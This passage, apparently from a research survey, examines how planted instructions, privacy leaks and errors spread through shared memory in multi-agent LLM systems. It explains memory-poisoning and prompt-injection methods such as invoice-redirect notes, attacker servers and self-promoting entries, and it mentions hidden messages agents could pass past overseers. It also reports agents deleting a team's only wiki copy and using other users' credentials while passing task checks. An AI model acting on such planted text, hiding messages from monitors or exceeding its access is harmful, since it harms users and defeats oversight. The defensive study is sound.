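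In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two box-office rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and the system gave the wrong answer, five, at step 19. The assistant had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and included the film below it. DeFA could correctly trace the error to step 16 because the log contained both the table and the comparison. If the assistant had posted only "five films" to a blackboard, an overseer could have traced the answer to the assistant but wouldn't have seen how the mistake happened.

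The table gives the percentage of Who&When runs that each method got right, with every method using GLM-5.2. ErrorProbe, which looks for anomalies and works backward from visible symptoms, came closest to DeFA in finding the exact step.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 |
| One step at a time | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 |
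| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8 | 43.5 | 65.2 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 |

DeFA found the exact step almost three times as often as the method that read the whole log at once. But if an answer within three steps counts as correct, its lead shrinks to about three points, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simpler method did better. A person who plans to read the relevant part of the log may gain little from the more elaborate method, but an automatic system that corrects one entry and continues the run needs the exact step.

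Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept only those in which the error caused a failure. On 300 of the text-based runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent for reading the whole log at once. For runs from multi-agent systems, DeFA found the right agent 85.4 percent of the time. It identified the type of error in only 41 percent of the 300 runs.

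Inserting errors makes the benchmark's labels more reliable, because its creators know what caused each failure. But an inserted error may be easier to notice than a natural one, and the benchmark's files can contain data left over from its construction that reveals where the errors are. *BLADE* (2026), which tests a different attribution method, removes this data.

Both benchmarks are easier than real oversight in one respect, because every run is a known failure, whereas an overseer usually has to notice that something went wrong before looking for the cause. The logs also contain tool results and intermediate steps that agents might never post to a shared store. Deng and colleagues use the log to judge whether correcting a step would have saved the run. Other researchers test this directly by changing the step and rerunning the agents, which is more convincing but requires a system that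 they can restart from that point.

### Stores that people can't read

An overseer can read a store only if it contains text or something that software can turn back into text. Lin and colleagues describe systems that keep memories as numbers computed by a model. One of them, MemT-1.0, stores new information by changing a matrix (a grid of numbers) without changing the model's learned parameters. No single entry in the matrix corresponds to a fact. To correct a stored fact, developers would need evidence of which changes to the matrix led the model to recall it.

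Other systems save a model's key-value state, the intermediate results it computes while reading a text, so that the model can use the text again without reprocessing it. KVUse, for example, saves the state for a user's profile and uses it in later recommendations. If agents shared states like these instead of written messages, an overseer could record every exchange but could not read what the agents had told each other.

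Keeping the original text alongside the saved state would help, but the two aren't always equivalent. Lin and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which a model made different decisions depending on whether it reused a saved state or reprocessed the same visible text. The saved state also contained information from the context where the model created it. Compressing a saved state can change when a model refuses requests, even if its general ability to predict text hardly changes. An auditor therefore needs to know everything the model read when it created the state, which model uses it now and whether any software has compressed it.

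Written entries can also have hidden meanings. Two scheduling agents could, for instance, pass a message through the order in which they list their free time slots. The times would all be correct, so an overseer who checked them would find nothing wrong. Nakamura and colleagues argue more broadly that an agent's actions can serve a hidden purpose and still look like valid steps towards the shared goal. It may not be feasible to verify that the actions have no such purpose.

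A harmful entry can get past an auditor even when it is written in plain language. When Das and colleagues had a language model review entries before they entered memory, the share of runs in which a later agent acted on an unwanted goal fell from 71 to 34 percent. In one scenario, an agent treated a team's wiki folder as a security risk and left a note asking for its deletion. A later agent deleted the folder, which held the only copy of the team's operating instructions. The note could look like a sensible precaution to anyone who didn't know what the folder contained.

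### The privacy cost of a common store

A shared store can give users access to information that others have entrusted to their own agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group whose agent records useful methods in a common "playbook". A scientist's entries might reveal the direction of unpublished work. If a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent could include that work in its summary, even if no one has attacked the system.

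*PiSAs* measures this kind of accidental disclosure in 265 invented workplace scenarios. Each fact is labeled with whether the task requires it and which users may know it. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting may need to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the employee has a medical appointment.

In one set of tests, each user had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents communicated without a coordinator. When the agents had no memory, 14.9 to 28 percent of restricted facts reached a user who shouldn't have had them, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. When the agents had both private memories and a shared store, 35.6 to 50 percent did. The memories also increased the share of necessary facts the agents gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points.

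An overseer who monitored only the agents' messages would have wrongly concluded that privacy had improved. With the strictest privacy prompt, the share of inappropriate facts in messages fell from 9.9 to 6.4 percent after the researchers added memory. Agents sent fewer messages because they could find information in memory, so many of the disclosures had moved there.

MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues (October 2026), examines search in a store that pools several users' entries. Lin and colleagues report that it traces leaks to searches that return another user's entries. In tests with synthetic users, developers could block the leaks by giving each user a separate part of the store, filtering searches by owner, or checking ownership before an entry reaches the agent. Commercial assistants commonly use such boundaries. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude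 tie memories to individual accounts, while the memory service Mem0 keeps different users' entries in the same database and separates them with labels.

These boundaries work only if the software enforces them in every kind of search. In 43.9 percent of 164 test searches, the system in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that named every writer correctly also returned entries it should have withheld. Its provenance records could help an overseer investigate these leaks, but they didn't prevent them.

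Agents may also act on information they shouldn't have seen. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents whose shared memory contained several users' login credentials. In 29 runs, an agent passed the official task-completion check while using another user's credentials. This happened mainly when the memory lacked app credentials for the user it was working for and contained one other set, worded as though it belonged to that user. The researchers found these cases by recording which account each action used. An overseer who checked only task completion would have counted them as successes.

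Deleting private information afterwards may not be enough. In a separate study also called *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested single-user memory systems. After the systems deleted a fact, a model could still work it out from related text in 18.3 percent of cases. In a separate test with images, the model could recover 12 percent of deleted facts from pictures stored with other facts.

An overseer who reads the whole store sees everyone's private data. Lin and colleagues propose letting authorised auditors trace an entry's full provenance, while other users may get a redacted version. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) recommend sparse connections between agents, which limit how many agents a hostile one can reach. Terrarium's boards could support both recommendations if an overseer could read every board and each agent could read only the boards it needed for its own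 decisions.

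## How do planted instructions spread through shared memory?

A planted instruction spreads when one agent stores it and another retrieves it, acts on it and writes it out again. Shared memory can speed this up because one entry can reach every agent that reads it, while agents that talk in pairs must pass the instruction on one conversation at a time. How much faster it spreads depends largely on retrieval. In tests from 2026, a memory system returned poisoned entries for nearly all related requests but for few unrelated ones. Instructions can also spread between assistants without shared memory, through documents their users exchange.

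### Four steps that must all succeed

Suppose a company's agents keep shared notes, and one of them reads an email in which an outsider claims that it is normal practice to copy outgoing invoices to an address that the outsider controls. For this planted instruction to spread, the agent must first store the claim as a note. When a second agent prepares an invoice, retrieval must put the note into that agent's context. The second agent must then follow the note and write the false practice down again, perhaps in an invoice template, where agents that never see the original note can pick it up.

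Contagion needs all four steps. If only the last one fails, the note can still affect every agent that retrieves it, but it doesn't travel any further. A simple formula shows how the steps combine:

R = k × s × r × a × w

The reproduction number R, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of other agents that each agent infected by planted instructions goes on to infect. It is the product of k, the number of agents that could read what an infected agent writes, and the probabilities that an entry is stored (s), retrieved (r), acted on (a) and written out again (w), each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The infection grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With ten possible readers and an 80 percent chance at every step, R is about 4.1. If the chance of retrieval drops to 5 percent, R falls to about 0.26. A common store raises k, while the design of the memory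 system largely determines r.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways text can enter an agent's long-term memory. The agent may obey a direct request to remember something, decide for itself that something is worth keeping, summarise a session that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first way requires text that looks like an instruction. For the others, a false but plausible statement can be enough, and a filter that looks for commands may miss it.

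Attackers don't need direct access to the memory to poison it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025) as an attack in which the attacker plants false records by sending the agent ordinary queries. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) summarises MURMUR (Patlan and colleagues, 2025) as a study of how poisoning spreads from one user to another through the state that an agent keeps for all of them.

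Long gaps between the steps make an attack harder to trace. Li and colleagues note that the run where the harm occurs may contain no hostile text from outside, because the agent inherited the instructions from an earlier run. An overseer who examined only the later run could trace the failure to a memory entry but not to the web page or email behind it. Li and colleagues also found that corrupted information, such as a wrong account detail, was a greater risk overall than planted instructions.

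### Agent Smith and the mathematics of contagion

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, modeled this kind of spread mathematically. It simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads images and text. The agents had no shared memory, and each kept its own record of recent chats and its own album of recent images.

In each round, the software randomly divided the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them off. The questioner retrieved an image from its album and sent it to the answerer with a question. The answerer replied and saved the image in its own album. Gu and colleagues altered one image in ways meant to be invisible to people. They tuned the changes so that the questioner would retrieve this image whatever it planned to discuss, and so that both agents would then produce a harmful text chosen in advance. An answerer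 that had saved the image could pass it on as a questioner in a later round.

Let cₜ be the share of agents that carry the image at the start of round t. In a large population, the share in the next round is

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)cₜ + βcₜ(1 − cₜ)/2

The infection rate β is the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it. The recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image during a round. The first term counts the carriers that keep the image. In the second, cₜ(1 − cₜ) is the chance that a pair consists of a questioner with the image and an answerer without it, and this is divided by two because there are half as many pairs as agents. Carriers don't always produce the harmful text, so Gu and colleagues define the infected share as pₜ = αcₜ, where α is the chance that a carrier produces it.

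While carriers are rare, each round multiplies their number by about 1 + β/2 − γ. If β > 2γ, this factor is above 1, and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, it settles at 75 percent. If β is 2γ or less, the image eventually disappears.

If one agent out of N has the image at the start, the number of rounds needed to reach a given share is approximately

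T = 2/(β − 2γ) × (log N + C)

where log is the natural logarithm and C depends on the two rates and the chosen share, but not on N. Larger populations therefore offer little protection. With β = 1 and γ = 0, an infection needs only about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion agents than through a million.

The simulations broadly followed this pattern. In one test with 256 agents, 14 percent produced the harmful text in round 8, 91 percent in round 16 and 99 percent in round 24. In the run with a million agents, the image reached almost all of them before round 32. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started that run with the image in 1,024 albums, so it didn't test whether a single infected agent would be enough at that scale.

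Agents in these simulations recovered when their albums dropped the planted image. Each album held a fixed number of images and discarded the oldest to make room for new ones. When Gu and colleagues reduced the album from six images to two, the share of agents producing the harmful text in round 16 fell from 88 to 54 percent. An append-only board, like those in Terrarium, keeps every entry. This preserves the evidence for an overseer, but it also leaves a planted entry available to every later reader.

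Planted text infected none of the agents in *Agent Smith*, but it did infect other models later that year. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated a town of GPT-4o agents that also talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The instruction reached all the agents after 4.7 turns in a town of ten and after about 10.7 turns in a town of fifty. Reaching five times as many agents took little more than twice as long, roughly as expected if the time grows with the logarithm of the number of agents.

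### One board or many conversations

If the number of infected agents doubles each round, starting from one agent, it takes about 20 rounds to infect a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If all the agents read the same board, one planted entry can reach them in a single round.

Doubling is a simplification that assumes each infected agent always meets a clean one, the instruction always works and no agent recovers. In Gu and colleagues' model, agents pass on the image only when they are questioners, so the number of carriers grows by at most half each round. With β = 1 and γ = 0, their equation gives 38 rounds for the image to reach 90 percent of a million agents.

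The one-round figure for the board depends on even stronger assumptions. Every agent has to read the board in that round, see the planted entry in the part it reads, and follow it before anyone removes it. A small system such as LbMAS comes close to meeting these assumptions because each agent that acts reads the whole board. A million agents would write far more than a model can read, so software would have to select entries for each agent, and many agents might never receive the planted one.

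Shared memory also lets a planted instruction reach every agent directly. In a chain of messages, one agent that ignores the instruction keeps it from reaching the agents after it. If each of five agents in a chain has a 90 percent chance of following an instruction it receives and passing it on, the fifth agent follows it only 59 percent of the time. If all five read the original entry in shared memory, each has a 90 percent chance of following it, whatever the others do.

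Lee and Tiwari compared teams in which every agent saw the full message history with teams in which agents saw only the part their predecessors passed on. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained the planted instruction, and agents such as a strategist, an editor and a writer then worked on the result. Instructions that told agents to copy them succeeded about 20 percent less often with partial histories. Instructions without this request rarely got past the second agent.

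When agents saw the full history, a planted instruction could affect the whole team without being copied from one agent to the next. Copying could even make an attack less effective. Stealing data required several agents to cooperate, with one fetching the data and another sending it out. In teams of more than three agents, instructions that left out the copying step did about 8 percent better on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying complicated the agents' work and gave them more chances to fail.

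Their experiment comes closest to testing the difference directly, but it used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old models. The agents also acted in a fixed order and read the complete history, whereas many shared stores use retrieval to select what each agent sees.

A later comparison gave mixed results. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) kept the agents' roles and connections fixed and changed only what each agent could see. Agents with private memory had their own records, while those with shared memory all saw the complete history of actions, observations and reasoning. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that teams running on GPT-4o completed.

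| Type of task | How agents communicated | Private memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Through a coordinator | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| Web browsing | Directly with each other | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Writing code | Through a coordinator | 17.5 | 23.8 |
| Writing code | Directly with each other | 20.6 | 15.0 |
| Using a desktop | Through a coordinator | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Using a desktop | Directly with each other | 13.6 | 18.2 |

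Hagag and colleagues report that one case clearly improved, two got worse and three showed no effect. The rise from 13.6 to 18.2 percent on harmful desktop tasks amounts to only two of 44 tasks. Among other models, shared memory raised the figure from 35 to 45 percent for a Llama model but lowered it from 3 to 1 percent for GPT-5.4. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the additional information can help an agent either recognise a harmful plan or carry it out.

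In all these tests, the harmful request came from the user, and Hagag and colleagues planted nothing in memory. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about the third step, whether agents act on harmful material, and don't show how far a planted entry would spread.

### How retrieval limits the spread

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often retrieval selects a planted entry in assistants that each served one user. They hid text in documents to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. They then tested separately whether the assistant stored the memory, whether the system retrieved it in a later conversation, and whether it changed what the assistant did.

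The share of false memories stored depended on the model and on whether the assistant or a separate memory manager decided what to save. When the assistant decided, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 percent of the false memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2 percent. When the memory manager decided, the figures fell to 75.0 and 13.6 percent.

For the later conversations, Pulipaka and colleagues mixed the false memories with harmless ones and had another model choose which to retrieve. Half the requests were related to the false memory. The table gives the range across six models. The figures for influence come from conversations in which the false memory was already in the assistant's context.

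| Outcome | Related requests | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved a false preference or belief | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Retrieved a memory intended to change actions | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| A false preference or belief influenced the response | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| A memory intended to change actions did so | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Unrelated entries seldom reach the assistant, and it usually ignores those that do. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory works best when it resembles useful background for the task, because the assistant can use it while still appearing to do what the user asked.

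These rates change the comparison between a board and a chain of conversations. Suppose each agent has a fixed chance q of retrieving a planted entry in each round and always follows it. After t rounds, the share of agents affected is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

If q is 92 percent, the entry affects 92 percent of the agents in the first round. If q is 5 percent, it takes 45 rounds to affect 90 percent of them. That is slower than the 38 rounds for a million agents meeting in pairs, although the figure for pairs assumes that every attempt at infection succeeds. New copies of the entry would raise the chance of retrieval, but the 45-round figure assumes that agents don't write any.

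Agents on a blackboard usually work on the same problem, so many of their queries probably relate to the same entries. A general memory store that serves a whole company receives more varied queries, so an entry about invoices might rarely reach an agent that schedules meetings. However, attackers can write entries to match the queries they expect. Pulipaka and colleagues did this by rewording false memories so they were closer in meaning to likely requests.

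A planted entry can also be written to raise its own ranking. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the planted instruction an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the instruction included a request for a high rating, it received a 10 every time. Each retrieval then made the memory count as recent again, which helped keep it near the top.

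Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs, HERMES and OpenClaw, with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES loads its saved memory into every session without selecting entries, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent asks it to. HERMES stored 66.67 percent of the planted entries, and those it stored influenced a later session 64.70 percent of the time. For OpenClaw, the figures were 34.25 and 17.40 percent. The share of attempts that changed later behaviour, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results, was about 43 percent for HERMES and about 5 percent for OpenClaw.

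HERMES also saves information more readily, so its way of loading memory explains only part of the gap. Dash and colleagues excluded memory stores with several users from their tests. Even so, loading everything into every session, as happens with the shared memory in *PiSAs*, removes the protection that selective retrieval provides.

### What happens to an entry over many sessions

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted entries over much longer periods of work. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each, in areas such as banking and travel. An agent does each task in a new session and carries over only its memory. The attacker adds text to a single tool result, usually during the first task, and then does nothing more.

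The benchmark measures each stage separately:

- **Insertion** is the share of runs in which any part of the planted text enters memory, even in different words.
- **Retrieval** is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns some of it.
- **Persistence** means that the system retrieved an entry from the original session.
- **Propagation** means that it retrieved an entry that the agent wrote or rewrote later.
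- **Behavioural reach** is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.
- **Task-level reach** is the share of all later tasks in which it does so.

Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems using GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model refined the planted text for each system. The table gives the results as percentages, for sequences whose tasks all came from one area. The column for later copies gives the percentage of retrievals containing planted material that included an entry written after the original session.

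| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Retrievals with later copies | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 62.8 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 37.3 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 53.5 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 46.1 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

Graphiti stored the planted text in every run but returned it in fewer than a third of later sessions. It keeps a record of each session but answers searches with short facts about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the record contained the complete planted text, but the returned facts omitted it. An overseer who searched these records would find the text and could easily overestimate how often the agent had seen it.

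The column for later copies shows the fourth step occurring within a single agent's memory. An agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, and that record becomes a second source for the same instruction. Later copies appeared in 18 to 40 percent of these retrievals before the refinement and in 37 to 63 percent after it. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

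Later copies of a planted instruction can use different words from the original. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that toxic text planted in agents' memory had a small but statistically clear effect on their behaviour even when a classifier rated the stored memory as clean. An overseer who searched only for the original wording could therefore miss some of the planted text's effects.

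The attacks were less effective when the memory already held a long record of ordinary work. In another set of tests, which mixed tasks from all four areas, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about fifty harmless conversations. Letta's retrieval of planted material fell from 55.7 to 7.9 percent, and the attacks no longer affected any later tasks. Memora still returned planted material in 44.2 percent of later sessions. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.3 percent of later tasks, but 45.2 percent of the runs included at least one such task.

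A busy shared store might dilute planted entries in the same way, but it would also have more readers, and each of them could write more copies of those entries. MemoryDojo tests one agent at a time, so it doesn't show which effect would be stronger in a team.

### Spread without a common store

Planted instructions can spread even between agents with private memories if documents pass between them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested assistants that each worked for one person, had their own memory and couldn't contact one another. For example, Alice's assistant might read a report containing a planted instruction and store the instruction in its memory. When it later helps her write a handover document, it can copy the instruction into the document. If Bob then asks his assistant to read the document, the instruction can enter that assistant's memory too.

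In the main tests, the attack relied on a server run by the attacker. Assistants tend to shorten or reword an instruction when they save it, so copies deteriorate as they spread. To counter this, infected assistants sent each new document to the server, which returned it with a fresh copy of the full instruction. An assistant only had to remember the attacker's goal and the need to use the server. Blocking assistants from sending files to outside services would stop the server from restoring the text.

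The main tests used 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, with one infected document at the start. The attacker's goal reached 38 percent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47 percent with Kimi-K2.6, 85 percent with GPT-OSS-120B and 98 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some assistants remembered the goal but lost the instructions for spreading it, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 71 percent kept enough to infect others. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studies ideas that spread through conversations between agents, counts an agent as infected only if its files contain both the idea and directions likely to make the agent pass it on.

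In larger groups, the infection had more time and more routes to spread. The researchers ran each model in three groups of 30 agents for up to 60 time steps, starting with three infected documents. The planted goal reached 60 to 80 percent of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 percent of those on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some chains of infection were eight agents long.

The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. An infection could spread only when a user asked a clean assistant to read an infected document, which happened less often than the random meetings in *Agent Smith*. In the main tests, 18 to 55 percent of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model. Assistants that read an infected document adopted the goal 69 percent of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

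Each agent infected early in the larger runs went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. *AgentWorm* (2026) gives a much higher reproduction number, 21 to 32, for a different attack that spreads through messages between agents. That figure is a projection from measured success rates, and it assumes that every agent has five active contacts per cycle and that an infected agent has a 5 percent chance of recovering per cycle. These assumptions give each infected agent many opportunities to infect others, whereas the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had to wait for their users to share and open documents.

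Agents also differed widely in how many others they infected, which the averages don't show. In the larger groups, 53 percent of infected agents infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69 percent of the transmissions. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single document directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps. Including the infections that those agents went on to cause, the document accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections.

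A document that many agents read works much like an entry on a shared board. It can pass a planted instruction directly to the agents that read it, and it remains available after the agent that wrote it has finished. Clearing one assistant's memory wouldn't stop the spread, since the assistant could pick up the instruction again from the next document that contains it.

Developers may also create shared stores by accident. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined whether software used to test agents kept separate runs apart. In the scoring system for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, attempts at the same task wrote their results to separate files but shared a workspace where one attempt could overwrite another's files. In a separate test, the researchers started a small service in one agent environment and read it from another, though the two shared no folder.

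## How do hallucinations and ordinary mistakes spread through shared memory?

Mistakes spread through shared memory when one agent writes down a guess or a rule and others build on it without checking. This can happen without an attacker. In tests from 2026, notes that suited one user led to wrong results for later users in 57 to 71 percent of runs. Factual errors can also fade as they pass between agents, as they did in chains of two or three agents that revised one another's answers. In teams of six, errors grew from round to round once someone had planted false claims or biased the checker.

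### From one guess to a shared belief

Suppose a team of agents is investigating why a company's website failed. One agent notices that a software update went out at 14:05, shortly before the failure, and suspects it was the cause. It hasn't checked the server logs, but it writes "Cause: 14:05 update" on the shared board. The other agents assume the cause has been confirmed, because the first agent expressed its doubts only in its chain of thought, which they can't see.

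An agent could write down how confident it is, much as Hearsay-II attached a rating to every entry. But language models often misjudge their own reliability. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports experiments in which GPT-5.3's confidence averaged 90 percent, but it was right 78 percent of the time.

A second agent now plans how to reverse the update, and a third drafts a notice to customers that blames it. When a fourth agent opens the board, it finds entries by three agents that look like independent agreement about the cause, although all three rest on the same guess.

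Suppose an update is one of two possible causes of a problem, both equally likely before anyone investigates, and an agent that investigates for itself picks the right cause 80 percent of the time. One report naming the update makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of it. Three independent reports naming it would make them 4³ = 64 to 1, or about 98 percent. If two of the agents copied the first, the odds are still 4 to 1. A log of who wrote each entry wouldn't reveal the copying, because the entries have three different authors. The overseer would also need to know what each agent had read before it wrote.

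Jamshidi describes how errors spreading through shared memory can lead a whole team to agree on a false claim and treat the agreement as evidence. Something similar happened in the HiddenBench tests by He and colleagues.

When the board gets too long, an agent may replace the entries with a summary such as "Three agents traced the failure to the 14:05 update." The summary leaves out the fact that no agent cited a log, which a reader could have seen in the original entries.

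### What a summary can hide

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* tested how much influence can survive summarising, using hostility instead of false claims. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini held four-message political discussions. The researchers ran 200 discussions twice, once with a hostile first agent and once with a constructive one, and kept everything else the same. After each message, the model updated a summary of under 80 words, which the next agent read along with the latest message.

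A toxicity filter rated every text from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. It flagged none of the summaries, but later replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one.

Some of this gap came from the previous message, which agents could also read. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, and the average change across all later messages was just 0.012. When a small Llama model was tested with both the summary and the previous message, the gap was 0.015. The researchers had also told the summariser to capture the tone of the discussion, so it isn't surprising that the summaries conveyed some hostility.

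When the researchers cleaned finished summaries, a gap of 0.086 remained, but when they cleaned each message before the model summarised it, the gap fell below 0.001. They didn't test whether summaries drop warnings about uncertain claims. If summaries do, a fact-checker would face a similar problem. In the website example, it would have to go back to the original entries to discover that nobody had checked the logs.

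### Right for one user, wrong for another

A stored entry can also cause mistakes even if it was correct when stored. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *No Attacker Needed*. Three people ask an agent how many patients a hospital admitted last year. The first means the previous calendar year and gets the correct answer, 0. The second specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months and correctly gets 2. The agent stores this definition in shared memory. When the third person asks the original question, the agent applies the stored definition and wrongly answers 2.

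Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination and divide it into three types:

- **Semantic contamination** changes what a request means. One user asks the agent to count microbiology cultures as lab tests, and the agent includes them in another user's list of the most common lab tests.
- **Transformation contamination** changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wants only "zero" or "nonzero" for a count of hospital visits, and a later user who needs the number gets "nonzero".
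- **Procedural contamination** changes the method. One user wants each patient counted once per procedure, and the agent uses this rule for someone who wants the total number of procedures.

The researchers tested two kinds of shared memory, using GPT-4o as the model. The first was the memory of EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It stores each question with background knowledge and the code that answered it, then retrieves similar records as examples for new questions. The researchers tested it on the medical databases MIMIC-III and eICU. The second was the conversation history in a simulated workspace on the messaging service Slack, where the agent sees all its past conversations with every user.

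The researchers wrote 34 harmless requests, each containing a rule that made sense for the user who gave it. They paired each request with up to three related tasks from other users, choosing only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the request in memory. They then added the request to memory and ran each task three times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the earlier request changed the result. The last column shows the results when a language model cleaned each entry before storage.

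| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3 | 68.9 | 44.4 | 59.6 | 41 |
| eICU | 88.9 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 33 |
| Slack | 83.3 | 20.0 | 66.7 | 57.4 | 6 |

These rates show what can happen when an agent retrieves a misleading entry, and they would probably be much lower in ordinary use. EHRAgent's memory held only five records in the tests, and the agent retrieved four of them each time. Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the earlier and later questions similar. With a large store, an agent would never retrieve many of the misleading entries.

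The cleaning model removed personal rules from each entry and kept the reusable part. If it couldn't separate the two, it was supposed to store nothing. This worked well on Slack, where the rules existed only in the conversation's text. In EHRAgent, the model removed a rule from the question but often left it in the code, which the agent then copied.

In one case, a user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when even for this user it should have compared the last reading with the first. The cleaning model deleted the instruction to give only the size, so the stored question looked normal, but it left the code unchanged. When someone later asked for the change without that instruction, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1.

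Some rules are easier to remove from code than others. A rounding rule may sit in a single command, and cleaning reduced transformation contamination on eICU from 67 to 7 percent. But a counting method can shape the whole program, and procedural contamination fell only from 64 to 50 percent on eICU and from 44 to 41 percent on MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent relied more on old code for MIMIC-III because that database is more complex.

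On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41 percent of the failed runs, so users would have noticed those failures. On eICU, 98 percent of failures before cleaning were wrong answers, with nothing to alert the user.

Labeling entries with their owners doesn't fully prevent such mistakes. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to ten stored preferences at a time, with seven places reserved for the current user's own. Other users' preferences were labeled with their owners and described in the prompt as weak hints. In one of the two benchmarks, the prompt also forbade agents to copy other users' exact values into their final actions.

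Hu and colleagues examined failed tasks in which an agent had seen other people's preferences. They confirmed that the agent had misapplied one of those preferences in 3.45 percent of these failures on VitaBench 2.0, a test of personal assistance, and 3.38 percent on MemoryCode, a coding test. Gemma 4-26B had the highest rate, 10.69 percent on MemoryCode. A case counted only if a language model confirmed it in three separate reviews. If two out of three were enough, the overall rate on MemoryCode would be 5.53 percent.

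Hu and colleagues found that agents did better when they shared procedures but kept preferences private. For Qwen 3.6-27B, this raised the share of correct steps in web-browsing tasks from 43.1 to 47.2 percent. The benefit depended on the quality of the procedures. In a separate test, the researchers replaced human demonstrations with recordings of agents' own attempts, which included unsuccessful actions. Agents that shared procedures then got 40.7 percent of steps right, compared with 40.4 percent for agents that didn't.

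*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that, across 20 models, the models corrected errors when researchers added facts that conflicted with their training, but unwanted preferences and instructions persisted in every case over ten turns. Stored preferences may persist because nothing in a model's training contradicts them.

### Do errors grow or fade along a chain?

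*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed factual errors through chains in which each agent read the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The study's software split each answer into separate factual claims, compared them with verified facts, and had a language model judge whether they were supported. It then combined the results into an average score from 0 to 1. Because the score reflects both how closely claims match the reference facts and how the model judges them, a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40 percent of the claims are false.

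Two measures describe what happens along a chain:

ρᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) / hᵢ₋₁

A = h_L / h₁

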